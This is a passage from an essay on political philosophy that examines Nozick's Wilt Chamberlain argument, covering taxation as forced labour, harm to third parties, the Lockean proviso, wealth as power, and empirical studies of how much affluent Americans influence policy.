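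This is a good reply to anyone who says that society owns the surplus. It is weaker against Fried's negative point, since a man can own his labour, sell it freely and still owe tax on the proceeds. Fitz-Claridge also considers the worry that "ownership" has no definite meaning, and responds by giving up the search for its essence. That seems sensible, but it makes Nozick's argument harder to defend. If no single concept of ownership determines what comes with a share, then the rights to spend it, to give it away and to keep whatever one is paid each need a separate argument.

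### Whether Chamberlain owes anyone anything

Politicians often defend taxes on the rich by pointing to what the rich have used, such as roads, courts and schools. In *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (*Journal of Libertarian Studies*, 2022), Jankovic and Block reject the idea that this use creates a debt. The fans use the same roads as Chamberlain, and he may not wear them out any faster, so a tax on his income charges him for using them more successfully. They also ask who would owe the debt for a company like Walmart, since its drivers, suppliers and customers profit from public roads as well as its shareholders. In their view, people have to pay only for what they agreed to pay for.

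This works well against the claim that Chamberlain owes money for the services he used, since their cost could easily be less than $100,000. But Rawls presented taxes as part of the terms on which everyone holds property, not as payment for services. Jankovic and Block, who disagree with him about nearly everything else, call this "a plausible defense" of the way welfare states ordinarily redistribute.

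Jankovic and Block are more hostile to another of Rawls's ideas, that the distribution of talent is morally arbitrary and so should not decide who is rich. They argue that if Chamberlain does not deserve his money because he was lucky to be born with his gifts, then nobody else deserves it either, and the state might as well make him throw it in a river. Redistribution would not get rid of luck either. A child whose parents can afford only a mediocre university is unlucky compared with one who goes to Harvard, and lucky compared with one who can't go at all. Jankovic and Block also cite the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl, who calculated that a strictly utilitarian tax system would charge Americans taller than six feet and earning $50,000 about $4,500 a year for their height. They think Rawls would have to tax height as well, since nobody deserves to be tall.

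There are reasons other than desert for giving people money. A state can pay for someone's medical care because she needs it, without supposing that she earned it. Nozick doesn't rely on desert either. According to the essay *History and Pattern*, he accepts that the distribution of talent is morally arbitrary but denies that this makes it unjust. *The Unwritten Theory of Justice* (Fried 2011) describes how Nozick and other libertarians separate the question of whether people deserve their talents from the question of whether they have a right to keep them and decide how to use them. This separation is reasonable. Nobody did anything to deserve two working kidneys, but that gives no one else a claim to either of them. However, a right to keep a talent and use it as one likes doesn't settle how much tax people should pay on what they earn with it.

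Jankovic and Block's arguments are too narrow to support their conclusion that Chamberlain "stands vindicated". They say they have tried to refute only the claim that redistribution makes the results of luck disappear, not Rawls's rule about the worst off.

### Forced labour

Nozick had an argument against taxing earnings that does not depend on who owned the quarters. He wrote that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor," reasoning that taking the earnings of some number of hours is like taking the hours. If Chamberlain works 1,000 hours over the season, a 40 per cent tax is like making him work 400 of them for other people.

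In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), Nozick supported this by comparing someone who works longer to buy extra goods with someone who prefers the time off. He asked how the state could legitimately seize the first person's goods to help the needy when it may not seize the second person's leisure for the same purpose. He also asked why someone who likes films, and has to earn the price of a ticket, should owe more than someone who is content to watch the sunset.

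The obvious objection to comparing taxation with forced labour is that a taxpayer can always decide to earn less, while a forced labourer cannot. Nozick expected this. In a passage quoted in *Nozick and Taxation as Forced Labor* (Noah 2023), he pointed out that other people deliberately use the threat of force to limit the choice to paying taxes or living at bare subsistence. Poverty and bad weather also limit what people can do, but without anyone threatening force.

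Taxes are enforced by threats, but so is property, since the police will also remove a man who sits in the arena without a ticket. Whether a threat wrongs someone depends on what he was entitled to do. A stallholder who has to give 40 per cent of her takings to the owner of the market in effect works 24 minutes of each hour for him, but nobody calls her a forced labourer, because she doesn't own the site. So the comparison with forced labour persuades only people who already think Chamberlain was entitled to the whole $250,000.

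Nozick can avoid this circle by appealing to his view that people own themselves, so that a state which claims part of their labour becomes, in his words, "a part-owner of you". That would protect Chamberlain's earnings whatever rights the fans had over their money. But self-ownership protects his labour better than his earnings. Suppose the shares under D1 consist of tokens that people can spend on anything, and that 40 per cent of every token's value goes into a common fund when someone earns it. Chamberlain knows this when he agrees to play. If he thinks the 15 cents a ticket he would keep is too little, he can ask for more or stay at home. The effect is the same as the tax, but he works only the hours he chooses. To call this forced labour, Nozick would have to say that Chamberlain has a right to be paid in tokens that keep their full value when he earns them.

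The answer is weaker if the fans give Chamberlain their own work instead of tokens. If each gave him one minute, he would receive nearly 16,700 hours of labour, more than eight years of full-time work. To take 40 per cent of this, a state would have to claim some of the labour itself. An egalitarian who is comfortable taxing ticket money may well hesitate here, and Nozick's argument is strongest in such cases.

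Philosophers still disagree about the comparison. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* (Moore 2021) defends it, but Nozick may have moved away from it. Richard Salsman reports that Nozick amended the view and later endorsed inheritance taxes. In 1989 Nozick called his old libertarian position "seriously inadequate", though in 2001 he said that rumours of his deviation from it were much exaggerated.

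### Nagel's second verdict and the burden of proof

Nagel also partly changed his mind. In his 1975 review, he accused Nozick of assuming rights without arguing for them. FEE, a libertarian think tank, considers this unfair because Nozick appealed to widely shared values, such as opposition to forced labour. By 1995 Nagel was defending the view that some rights hold even when violating them would prevent greater harm. He later called Nozick's account of how such rights work fundamentally important in his foreword to the fortieth-anniversary edition of Nozick's book.

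The blogger Mark Friedman, in Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, treats this as a partial retraction, which it is, but it doesn't extend to Chamberlain. In the same foreword, Nagel says that liberals do not count an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property among the rights that nobody may violate. Friedman finds this arbitrary and asks why people's autonomy protects even hateful speech but not their decisions about their own resources. An egalitarian can answer that we first have to settle which resources are their own. A society must decide what shares of wealth include before it hands them out, whereas it can protect free speech without deciding how much speech each person gets.

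The charge of circularity defeats the argument Nozick set out to give. He promised to let readers choose any D1 and to show them that their own principle fails. A reader who chooses taxable shares can agree that every fan paid freely and still end up at D3 with her principle intact. Nozick can object that these are the wrong sort of shares, but then he needs his theory of property to refute her, and the example was supposed to work without that theory.

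Writing the tax into D1 doesn't make it just. If Nozick has to justify leaving it out and giving people full ownership, the egalitarian also has to justify taking $100,000 from a man who cheated nobody. Higher rates are harder to justify. At 40 per cent Chamberlain still keeps most of what the fans paid him. At 95 per cent he would keep $12,500 and would not play, so the fans could not use their right to spend their money on watching him.

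## The interests of people outside the exchange

Nozick thinks that if the fans own their quarters outright and may give them to Chamberlain untaxed, nobody else has grounds for complaint. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asks how a transfer between two people could give a third person a claim on part of what was transferred, when that person had no claim on anything the two held before. People who stayed at home still have the money they had under D1. The Essential Scholars introduction to Nozick concludes that those who don't care about basketball "aren't negatively affected".

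In a footnote, Nozick responds to the objection that the payments might change what a third party can do with her own holdings, which he calls her "feasible options". He asks whether it would matter if the two people had produced the same effect by using their holdings separately. He adds that the objection doesn't arise for things that are good in themselves, such as pleasant experiences, supposing that people could transfer them, because a pleasant afternoon is just as pleasant however many of them other people have. He finds it incomprehensible that a third party's mere envy of someone who now has more than she does could support a claim of justice.

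But the fans pay in money, which is useful only for what it will buy. So the remark about experiences leaves open the case Nozick is discussing. He returns to it a dozen pages later, when he considers how people can come to own things nobody owned before.

### What a share will buy

Cohen replied that third parties keep their money but may still lose something. In a passage that *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* quotes, he says that a person's "effective share" depends on what she can do with what she has, which depends partly on how much other people have and how evenly it is distributed. She will often be better placed if they hold equal amounts than if a few hold a great deal. Third parties, "including the as yet unborn", may therefore have an interest against the contract. The fans may also lose from the result, but they got to see the games in return.

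Suppose a cottage by a lake comes up for auction. A woman who has never watched basketball wants it more than anyone else in town, and would give $6,000 of her $10,000 for it. Under D1 nobody else would bid above $5,000, so she gets it for a little more than that. If the auction takes place after the season instead, Chamberlain has $260,000 and bids $20,000. She still has her $10,000, but she can no longer afford the cottage. Her complaint isn't envy, because she would have it even if she had never heard of Chamberlain and knew only that the price had gone up.

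The effect on housing in general is harder to predict, because the fans now have less money to bid with. Suppose the town has a million fans and a fixed stock of housing, and everyone spends a fifth of their $10,000 on it. A thousand stars then each collect 25 cents from every fan. Each fan is $250 poorer and spends $50 less on housing, so the fans' total spending on housing falls by $50 million. How much more the stars spend on housing depends on their tastes. The table shows how much housing the woman could buy with her budget of $2,000.

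| Share of their new money that the stars spend on housing | Change in the price of housing | What her $2,000 buys, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.25% | $2,025 |
| 20% | none | $2,000 |
| 40% | +2.5% | $1,951 |
| 100% | +10% | $1,818 |

A third party gains from the stars' wealth if they care less about housing than the fans do. She loses if they have a taste for houses or buy homes as investments, though she loses less if builders can build more homes. If there were one Chamberlain instead of a thousand, and he spent 40 per cent of his gain on housing, she would be about five cents worse off. Cohen said only that third parties *may* have an interest against the contract. The figures support that claim but don't show that third parties usually have such an interest.

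### Which losses count

Nozick's remark about people who act separately is apt here. Suppose Chamberlain had never played, and a neighbour with $10,000 had taken a liking to the lake and bid $7,000 for the cottage. The woman would still have lost it, and few people would say the neighbour had wronged her. If living by the lake became fashionable, prices could rise by far more than 2.5 per cent while everyone's holdings stayed equal. So an egalitarian can't claim that people have a right to whatever their money would have bought if others had behaved differently.

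But the neighbour gives up seven tenths of everything he has and Chamberlain only a thirteenth, so Chamberlain's bid mainly shows that he has more money. When people hold equal sums, whoever wins the cottage has to give up more of other things than anyone else was willing to, which is a reason to think the result fair.

This gives the egalitarian a reason to call D2 unjust besides its not fitting the pattern. If she favoured equal shares because they let people bid for scarce things on equal terms, she can object that people in D2 can no longer do so. But this objection applies to lakeside land and hardly at all to candy, because a factory can always make more candy. And someone who favoured D1 only because equal sums seemed fair in themselves can't make it.

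A libertarian can accept all this and still deny that the woman has a *right* to better terms. *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice* points out that in Nozick's theory people acquire rights to specific goods, not to a level of satisfaction, so it would be unjust for the state to reshuffle their goods by force even if this hurt nobody. People who trade voluntarily presumably don't injure themselves, but they may injure others, and the theory doesn't ordinarily condemn the trade when they do.

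Another paper, *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, adds a distinction that makes the egalitarian's task harder. I may owe it to my mother to attend her birthday party, although nobody may force me to go. She has a right to my company in a broad sense, but not in the narrower sense that covers only duties others may enforce. Perhaps a rich man likewise ought to leave the cottage to a woman who has set her heart on it. But to justify taxing Chamberlain, the egalitarian must show that he has an enforceable duty, because the tax collector will use force if he doesn't pay.

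The egalitarian therefore has to say which losses give people an enforceable claim. She can't include all of them, or the shopkeepers whose rivals cut their prices would have a claim too. A more promising rule would count only the loss of something that the starting shares were supposed to secure. If the point of D1 was that everyone could afford a decent home, a woman who misses out on a cottage has no claim. But if rents rose until they took half of her $10,000 instead of a fifth, she would have lost much of what her share was for, even though she still had the whole $10,000.

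### People who are not yet born

Nozick says that third parties still have their shares, but this doesn't apply to people who never had one. Suppose the thousand stars play for twenty seasons, and ignore whatever else people earn or spend. Each fan has paid $5,000 and each star has collected about $5 million. A fan's child born then enters a household with $5,000, while a star's child enters one with about a thousand times as much. This gap comes from tickets the fans chose to buy, and neither child had a say in it. Both children were born after the society distributed D1, so neither received a share. The same would be true of anyone else who came later, including digital minds.

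Libertarians can fairly reply that if the parents had spent $5,000 on holidays, their daughter would have no claim against the hotel. Children have never had a right to whatever their parents might have saved. An egalitarian can agree and still hold that somebody, though not necessarily the stars, must provide the daughter with a fair share, because she is a new member of a society that promised its members fair shares.

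Nozick also thinks that private owners do a good deal for people who come later, because some owners save resources to sell to future buyers. For example, the owner of a forest who expects timber prices to rise has a reason to leave the trees standing. This seems right, and common ownership often does worse. But even if more forest is left, the fan's daughter may still be unable to afford any of it.

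Her complaint also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Twenty years of a different distribution of wealth would have changed who met whom, and so which children were born. She probably can't say that she would have been better off without the ticket sales, because without them she would never have existed. Egalitarians can avoid this problem by saying that each generation should start on fair terms, whoever its members turn out to be. Nozick needs a similar reply, because his own protection for latecomers seems to rest on a comparison with a world where all land had stayed unowned, and hardly anyone now alive would have existed in that world.

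### The Lockean proviso

That protection comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick noticed that this condition seems to rule out permanent ownership. If Z is the first person to find no land left, then Y, who took the last plot, broke the condition by leaving Z nothing to take, so Y doesn't own that plot. But then X, who took a plot just before Y, left Y with none that he could rightly take, so X broke the condition too. The same reasoning applies to everyone before X, back to A, who took the first plot.

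Nozick weakens Locke's condition on acquiring property. When someone fences a field, other people lose the chance to own it and the freedom to use it, for instance to graze animals there. Under Nozick's version, the Lockean proviso, the lost chance to own doesn't count, and the lost use matters only if it leaves them worse off. Other benefits can make up for it. Private property lets people who can make land produce more acquire it, lets someone with a new idea try it without persuading a committee, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a person has a complaint only if other people's acquisitions leave her worse off on balance, and the owners must then compensate her but needn't give up what they own.

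The proviso also limits what people may buy. Nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, so nobody may take some of it and then buy the rest. If several people own water holes in a desert and all but one dry up, the owner of the last may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought is not his fault. Likewise, someone who owns the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave. Nozick holds that these owners never had the right to let a traveller die of thirst or send the sailor back into the sea, because every property title carries what he calls the "historical shadow" of the proviso. In his view, the emergency therefore does not override their rights.

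Nozick takes a narrow view of which harms to others can limit property rights. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the patients have lost nothing they would have had without him. The same holds for someone who finds a useful substance in a remote place and takes all of it, but Nozick is less sure how long that right should last. As the years pass, somebody else would have been more likely to find it, so he suggests that the finder's right to leave it to his heirs might be limited. He also doesn't count the harm that a new competitor does to an established seller.

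As a player, Chamberlain is plainly in the researcher's position. People who miss his games are no worse off than if he had never played, so he may charge what he likes. He is not in that position when he spends the money on lakeside land, because the lake was there before him. The proviso does not limit the size of his fortune. It could restrict what he buys with it, but only if his purchases left other people worse off than the baseline.

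### How much the water hole concedes

*Inequality, Freedom, and Power* treats the water hole as a clear example of Cohen's point, and the example does answer Nozick's question about third parties. A traveller has no claim on one owner's water while the other holes are full, but has a claim when they run dry. Nozick also gives a version with sales, in which a buyer makes secret offers to all the owners of some substance at the same moment, and each sells, supposing that he can easily get more from the others. Nozick says that no single transfer breaks the proviso, but that the original acquisitions and all the later transfers together do. So voluntary sales by people who owned what they sold can leave a third party with a claim that nobody could have made before.

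A libertarian will answer that the traveller had a conditional claim all along. The condition was part of every title from the day someone first took the water, and the drought only brought it into effect. This reply is coherent, but an egalitarian can reply in the same way that every title under D1 carried the condition that holdings never become so unequal that other people can't afford a home, and that the thousandth star brought that condition into effect. Neither side can then rely on the fact that each sale was harmless, and both have to argue about which conditions property carries.

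The blog post goes further and concludes that the state may stop people from building up fortunes that make the many subservient to the few. The water-hole case doesn't support that conclusion, because people in a desert will die without water, whereas the non-fan in the town has lost at most a tenth of her housing. Nozick expects the proviso almost never to take effect in trade, because the price of the remaining supply rises as one person buys it up. He adds that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he took precautions, an exception that again protects people who contribute something that nature didn't.

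Most of the dispute is really about the baseline. John Q (2016), in *Locke + Nozick = Locke*, asks the natural question about Nozick's belief that free markets make nobody worse off: "Compared to what?" He says it can't be compared with life under existing institutions, since Nozick never claims that everyone would gain by the change to a minimal state. He supposes that Nozick must have in mind a war of all against all, and thinks that the whole case collapses once we make the comparison with existing institutions instead. (He also says that Nozick doesn't address the harm trade may do to others, which is wrong, as the footnote on feasible options and the proviso both show.)

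The philosopher Chris Bertram corrected him in the comments. Nozick compares people's condition with what it was before anyone owned anything privately, which need not have been a war. Bertram's reading fits the text better, though Nozick admits that the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. Bertram thinks another of Nozick's footnotes shows he was confused about the baseline. The French socialist Charles Fourier had argued that civilisation took away people's freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt, and so owed everyone a guaranteed minimum. Nozick replied that it owes compensation only to people whom it has left worse off overall. That is consistent with the proviso, but it means his minimal state might owe something to its poorest members, and someone would have to work out which ones.

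There can't be many of them if the baseline is as low as he thinks. Suppose that a person living off unowned land could get the equivalent of $1,000 (another invented figure). The non-fan had $10,000 under D1. If rich buyers drove up prices until her money bought only a fifth of what it used to, she would still be at twice the baseline and so would have no complaint by his standard. An egalitarian who began from D1 because it was a just distribution has no reason to accept such a low standard. But D1 is too high a baseline, since it would also protect her against changes in fashion and ordinary competition. The egalitarian needs a baseline somewhere in between, perhaps a guarantee that people can go on bidding for land, housing and other scarce necessities on roughly equal terms.

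Nozick also argues that even a generous rule about natural resources would leave most fortunes intact, because only part of what people own comes from nature. He cites the libertarian economist David Friedman, who suggested that land rents and raw materials account for at most 5 per cent of American national income. Nozick himself notes that this estimate leaves out present wealth that people built up from such income in the past. It is also an average over the whole economy, and poor tenants in a crowded city may pay much more than 5 per cent of their income for the use of land.

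### Whether the harm is real

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack restated Nozick's case in a 2002 article on self-ownership, Marxism and egalitarianism, which Rodgers and Rodgers quote at length. He found two arguments in the Chamberlain story. The first is the demand to explain where the injustice in D2 came from, which Mack turned into a dilemma. If the egalitarian points to something wrong with the transactions, she gives up the view that only the pattern matters, and if she points to the pattern, she explains nothing. The second is that people who promise everyone a just share can't keep the promise, because they will keep revising what the share is.

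Gordon Barnes (2016), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux?*, answered that the explanation may lie in the consequences, a possibility Mack's dilemma leaves out. Chamberlain's gain hurts nobody much, but many similar transactions could together cause extreme inequality, which could harm people in other ways. An egalitarian might name power over others and higher housing prices among those harms.

Barnes considered two replies a libertarian might make. The first is that the consequences of free choices have no bearing on justice, which he found implausible and thought Mack did too. The second is that the consequences will be good overall. Mack had asked what reason there was to think that the side effects of large fortunes, taken together, would be bad. Barnes answered that this is a question of fact and that Mack offered no evidence about it. He thought the dispute showed how hard it is to settle political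 questions by argument alone.

Rodgers and Rodgers object that Barnes has overlooked both the provisos and the evidence. Nozick's proviso covers the combined effects of many transfers. Mack's "self-ownership proviso" forbids people to use their property in ways that severely nullify other people's ability to put their talents and energies to work in the world. The test is whether people still have opportunities, not whether anything is left for them to claim. Mack's example is Hong Kong, where no unowned land is left but opportunities have multiplied. As for the evidence, Rodgers and Rodgers point out that Nozick listed the familiar economic benefits of private property and cited Friedman, and that Mack, in an earlier article, cited two books of economic history about how the West became rich.

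They are right that neither man ignored consequences, and Barnes should have looked at Mack's other work. But they give up much of the explanatory argument with this defence. If a long series of innocent transfers can violate a proviso, then Mack already accepts one explanation of how harmless steps can make a just world unjust, and he disagrees with the egalitarian only about how bad things must get first.

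The evidence Rodgers and Rodgers cite also does more to show that the provisos are met than to answer Barnes. Books on the rise of the West can show that people in market societies live far better than their ancestors did, which is good evidence that they are above Nozick's baseline and have the opportunities Mack wants for them. But Barnes was asking about the effects of extreme inequality *within* such a society. The countries those books describe also taxed their rich and used the money to pay for schools, so we can learn little from their success about what a thousand untaxed Chamberlains would do. Rodgers and Rodgers acknowledge that they aren't trying to settle that question.

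Barnes hasn't settled whether compounded inequality does outsiders serious harm, either. He says that it could, but in the housing example a modest difference in what the stars liked to buy was enough to turn the non-fan's loss into a gain. Who has to produce evidence depends on the claim. Nozick claims that every distribution that arises from D1 by voluntary payments is just, however large the fortunes, so one realistic case of serious harm to outsiders would be enough to put his claim in doubt. But an egalitarian who wants to take $100,000 from Chamberlain this year has to show that fortunes like his do enough damage to justify it.

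### What each side can promise

Mack's argument about promises doesn't depend on a third party, or even on a trade. Two neighbours start with $10,000 each. One spends $8,000 on holidays and the other saves everything. If justice requires equal holdings, the saver now owes the spender $4,000. Mack says people under such a principle could never know what was theirs, since someone else's extravagance might turn part of it into another person's property.

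Barnes answered that a promise can be more or less specific. Even a libertarian can't promise people the exact value of their future holdings, because nobody knows what the market will pay. If a vague promise is enough, the libertarian can promise people whatever others freely give them for their goods and work, and the egalitarian can promise them whatever best fits the pattern. Barnes saw no level of specificity in between at which the promise would be worth having and only the libertarian could keep it.

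Rodgers and Rodgers argue that a libertarian can promise that what is yours stays yours unless you do something to change that, whatever anyone else does. This promise would be worth having, and the saver's case shows why someone who enforces strict equality at every moment can't make it. But an income tax at a rate announced beforehand leaves the saver's $10,000 alone, and Rodgers and Rodgers themselves allow that people can plan under taxes that don't try to preserve a particular distribution.

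But the promise covers less than it seems to. The non-fan keeps her $10,000 whatever the stars do, but nobody can promise her that it will still pay for somewhere to live. A libertarian who accepts Nozick's proviso must also allow exceptions to the promise. When the other water holes dried up, the owner of the last one lost the right to set his own price, even though he had done nothing. Rodgers and Rodgers say that such cases are rare and restrict only how people may use what they own. An egalitarian could say much the same of a tax that applied only to very large fortunes.

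## Whether great wealth is power over others

An egalitarian who wants to tax only very large fortunes needs an objection to them that doesn't apply to small ones. Cohen offers one in a passage quoted in *Inequality, Freedom, and Power*. He says that one reason to limit what people hold, however they got it, is to keep them from acquiring "an unacceptable amount of power over others".

This objection applies however the fortune was acquired. A gift of $250,000 from one rich admirer would give Chamberlain as much power as a million quarters from fans. A rich man may have power over people who need work, over people who need something he owns, or over the government, and a remedy for one kind of power may do nothing about the others.

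### Workers and buyers

In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen (1995) compares modern capitalism with slavery. The law no longer lets anyone own a worker, so everyone has the right not to work for anyone else. But only people with enough property can use this right. Cohen says the others face "a structure generated by a history of market transactions" that leaves them no choice but to work for some person or group.

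One season of basketball doesn't create such a structure. Each fan still has almost all of her $10,000, and nobody has to work for Chamberlain. But suppose it takes $8,000 to set up a small workshop. After a thousand stars have played for twenty seasons, each fan is down to $5,000 and can no longer afford to set one up, while the stars could buy all the workshops in town. If they did, she would have to look for a job with one of the stars.

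A libertarian can answer that a thousand stars would have to compete for workers, so any star who treated a worker badly would lose her to another. That competition limits what any one employer can do to her, but she would still need an employer.

Nozick denies that this makes her work involuntary. He imagines 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The two most desirable people marry each other, then the next two, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks this last couple still marries voluntarily, because the others only did what they had a right to do. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve. The argument is convincing about marriage, since nobody owes it to anyone else to marry them. Whether it also applies to work depends on whether the owners had a right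 to everything they bought, which Cohen disputes.

Owners' power over workers depends more on how little the workers have than on how much the owners have. A worker with nothing can't turn down a bad job, whether it comes from a billionaire or a shopkeeper, but with a guaranteed income she could turn down either. This is a reason to guarantee people a minimum. A tax on large fortunes might pay for it, but so might other taxes.

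Power over buyers doesn't depend much on total wealth either. If Chamberlain outbids a woman for a cottage, she loses the cottage, but he can't tell her what to do. He would have power over her if he owned every home in town and could set the rent. A man who owns the only well in a village has more power over buyers than a man with $260,000 in the bank, even if the well is all he owns. Breaking up the monopoly or regulating its prices would reduce this power more directly than taxing fortunes.

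### Owning and commanding

Libertarians also reply that a rich athlete commands nobody. Chamberlain can offer people money, but they are free to refuse it. Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, gives this reply a philosophical basis, though he is writing about Locke, not Chamberlain.

Locke thought that people without a government were equal because none of them had authority over the others. But they did have property, and if you own the field next to mine, you can order me off it. If your field is twice as big, you can order me off twice as much land, so owning a lot of land seems a bit like ruling.

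Owens thinks the two are different, and he explains the difference by separating freedom from liberty. My freedom, in his sense, covers the things I may arrange as I see fit, such as my body and my field. My liberty is my right to act on what I know about my own obligations. If you tell me to leave your house, you reduce my freedom. But I still have to decide for myself whether I ought to leave, and if I get it wrong, the fault is mine.

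A judge who orders me to leave takes that decision away from me. I have to obey even if I know the ruling is mistaken, and if obeying turns out to be wrong, the blame falls on the judge. Owens calls this directive authority. He thinks it needs a special justification, which comes from the need to settle people's disagreements about their rights. Wealth alone doesn't give anyone this authority. Owens mentions American tribes, described by the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, whose chiefs had many more wives and much more prestige than other people but could give few or no orders.

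He also thinks that force raises a special problem, because people who give in to it are no longer fully responsible for what they do. A bank clerk who injures a colleague under a robber's threat has an excuse, and the robber takes on the blame. A legitimate judge can answer this problem, because people go to a judge to hand over responsibility for the decision. A landowner has no such general answer, so whether he may drag a trespasser off his field depends on the case.

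Cohen treats power as a matter of degree. The more one person owns, the less other people can do, so more equal shares would reduce the problem. Owens draws a distinction of kind, since the judge would have just as much authority if all the fields were the same size. He still allows that everyone's equal interest in freedom may support a presumption that holdings should be roughly equal. His argument therefore doesn't refute most of Cohen's complaint, but it does show that Cohen can't simply rely on our dislike of taking orders.

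Owens's contrast between owners and judges also protects Chamberlain less than a libertarian might hope. Owens lists employers beside governments and parents as people who issue commands. A rich man commands nobody by buying things, but he does command the people he hires. The justification Owens gives for judges doesn't obviously apply to a restaurant owner who tells a waiter to shave off his beard. Owens also acknowledges that his contrast holds for property before courts enforce it. Nozick's minimal state has courts and police, so an owner there can call on people who do have directive authority. Someone who owns half the town can have them remove people from that half.

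### The state as a prize

Even someone with no employees and no monopoly could use a fortune to influence the government. Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rich people want political power largely because the state can hand out economic benefits, so expanding the state to keep them from using it only makes it more valuable to control. He thinks a minimal state would be the least attractive to capture, because it would have no such benefits to give.

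Some American lobbying fits this account. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, mention drug companies and hospitals that have lobbied for more health care spending, defence contractors for more weapons, and a farmers' organisation for agricultural subsidies. If the state spent nothing on these things, these groups would have less to lobby for.

But the courts of a minimal state would still be worth capturing. They would have to decide how much smoke a factory may release before it violates its neighbours' rights, and which holdings must go back to the heirs of people who were robbed. For someone whose title to his land is doubtful, influence over the court could be worth as much as the land. Many rich people also want lower taxes, and a minimal state would give them that without their having to lobby for it. Nozick's argument works best against officials who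 can grant favours to particular people. A tax at a published rate, with equal payments to everyone, would leave officials far fewer favours to sell, although the rich would still have a reason to lobby for exemptions.

Another libertarian reply is that if the trouble is money in politics, the state should limit political spending and leave people's fortunes alone. This is sensible, but it is awkward for anyone who believes that the fans gave Chamberlain full ownership of their quarters. If the $250,000 is entirely his, he may spend it on television advertisements for a candidate, provided a station agrees to run them. A law against this would forbid what Nozick called a capitalist act between consenting adults. Libertarians can consistently ban bribery because an official who sells a verdict cheats the people who were owed a fair one, but that reason does not apply to buying an advertisement,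 which cheats nobody.

### Whose wishes American policy follows

Whether rich people have more influence over governments is a question of fact, and the best-known research on it comes from the United States. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question they estimated support for the change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they called affluent. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

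Support from either income group made a change more likely when Gilens and Page analysed the groups separately. When they put both groups and the interest groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, while the one for affluent support fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that going from the lowest level of support to the highest raised the chance of adoption from 0 to 100 per cent.) The model predicted an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured a change, and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. The predicted chance stayed near 30 per cent however many middle-income people favoured the change.

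These results made the study famous, but the whole model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The affluent group was also not very rich, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page argued that the views of truly wealthy people probably differ from those of middle-income people in the same direction, and by more. In a survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 per cent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 per cent, and at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. This is reasonable evidence about what very rich people want, but it doesn't show how often policy matches their preferences.

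Interest groups mattered too, and business groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups. Business groups' positions were almost uncorrelated with the views of affluent people. So some of the political power that people attribute to rich individuals may belong to companies, and a limit on personal fortunes would not restrict companies' lobbying budgets.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same 1,779 questions to measure how often the affluent and the middle-income group disagreed. Majorities of both groups wanted the same thing on 1,594 questions, or 89.6 per cent. On the other 185, the two groups got their way almost equally often, the affluent 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times.

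This count makes the groups look more equal than they were, because blocking a change in the United States is much easier than making one. Changes that only the affluent majority wanted happened 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that only the middle-income majority wanted. Branham and colleagues report this difference as just statistically significant, though it would miss the usual threshold on a stricter two-sided test. Their figures that include the poor (the 10th percentile of income) suggest a somewhat larger advantage for the affluent.

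| Groups with a majority in favour | Policies | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20.4% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38.5% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

Changes that the poor and the middle both wanted, but the affluent opposed, were adopted no more often than changes that no group wanted. Changes that only the affluent wanted were adopted almost as often as those that everyone wanted. Several of these rows contain few policies, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the affluent seem to have had an advantage. The changes they won over the objections of the middle included 15 conservative ones, but also 8 liberal ones, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

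Both studies can be right about the same data, mostly because only one of them takes account of the policies on which the groups agreed. When majorities of both groups supported a change, it passed 44 per cent of the time if the affluent were keener on it and 35 per cent if the middle-income group were. Gilens and Page's model captures this difference, which a count of disagreements leaves out.

An egalitarian might say that this agreement is irrelevant, since someone who always gets what she wants only because a powerful man also wants it has no power of her own. Gilens and Page make a similar point when they call this situation "democracy by coincidence". That is right about power, but the more two groups agree, the less harm the richer group's influence does to the other. If they want the same thing nine times out of ten, the harm is smaller than someone reading the headlines might think.

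### A disputed finding

The political scientist Peter Enns has challenged the earlier work by Gilens that led to these studies. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. His 2026 paper, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises how Gilens tested whether the poor had any influence. Gilens looked only at policies where one group's support was more than 10 percentage points higher than the other's. Enns shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

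Here is an invented example with four policies.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 32% |

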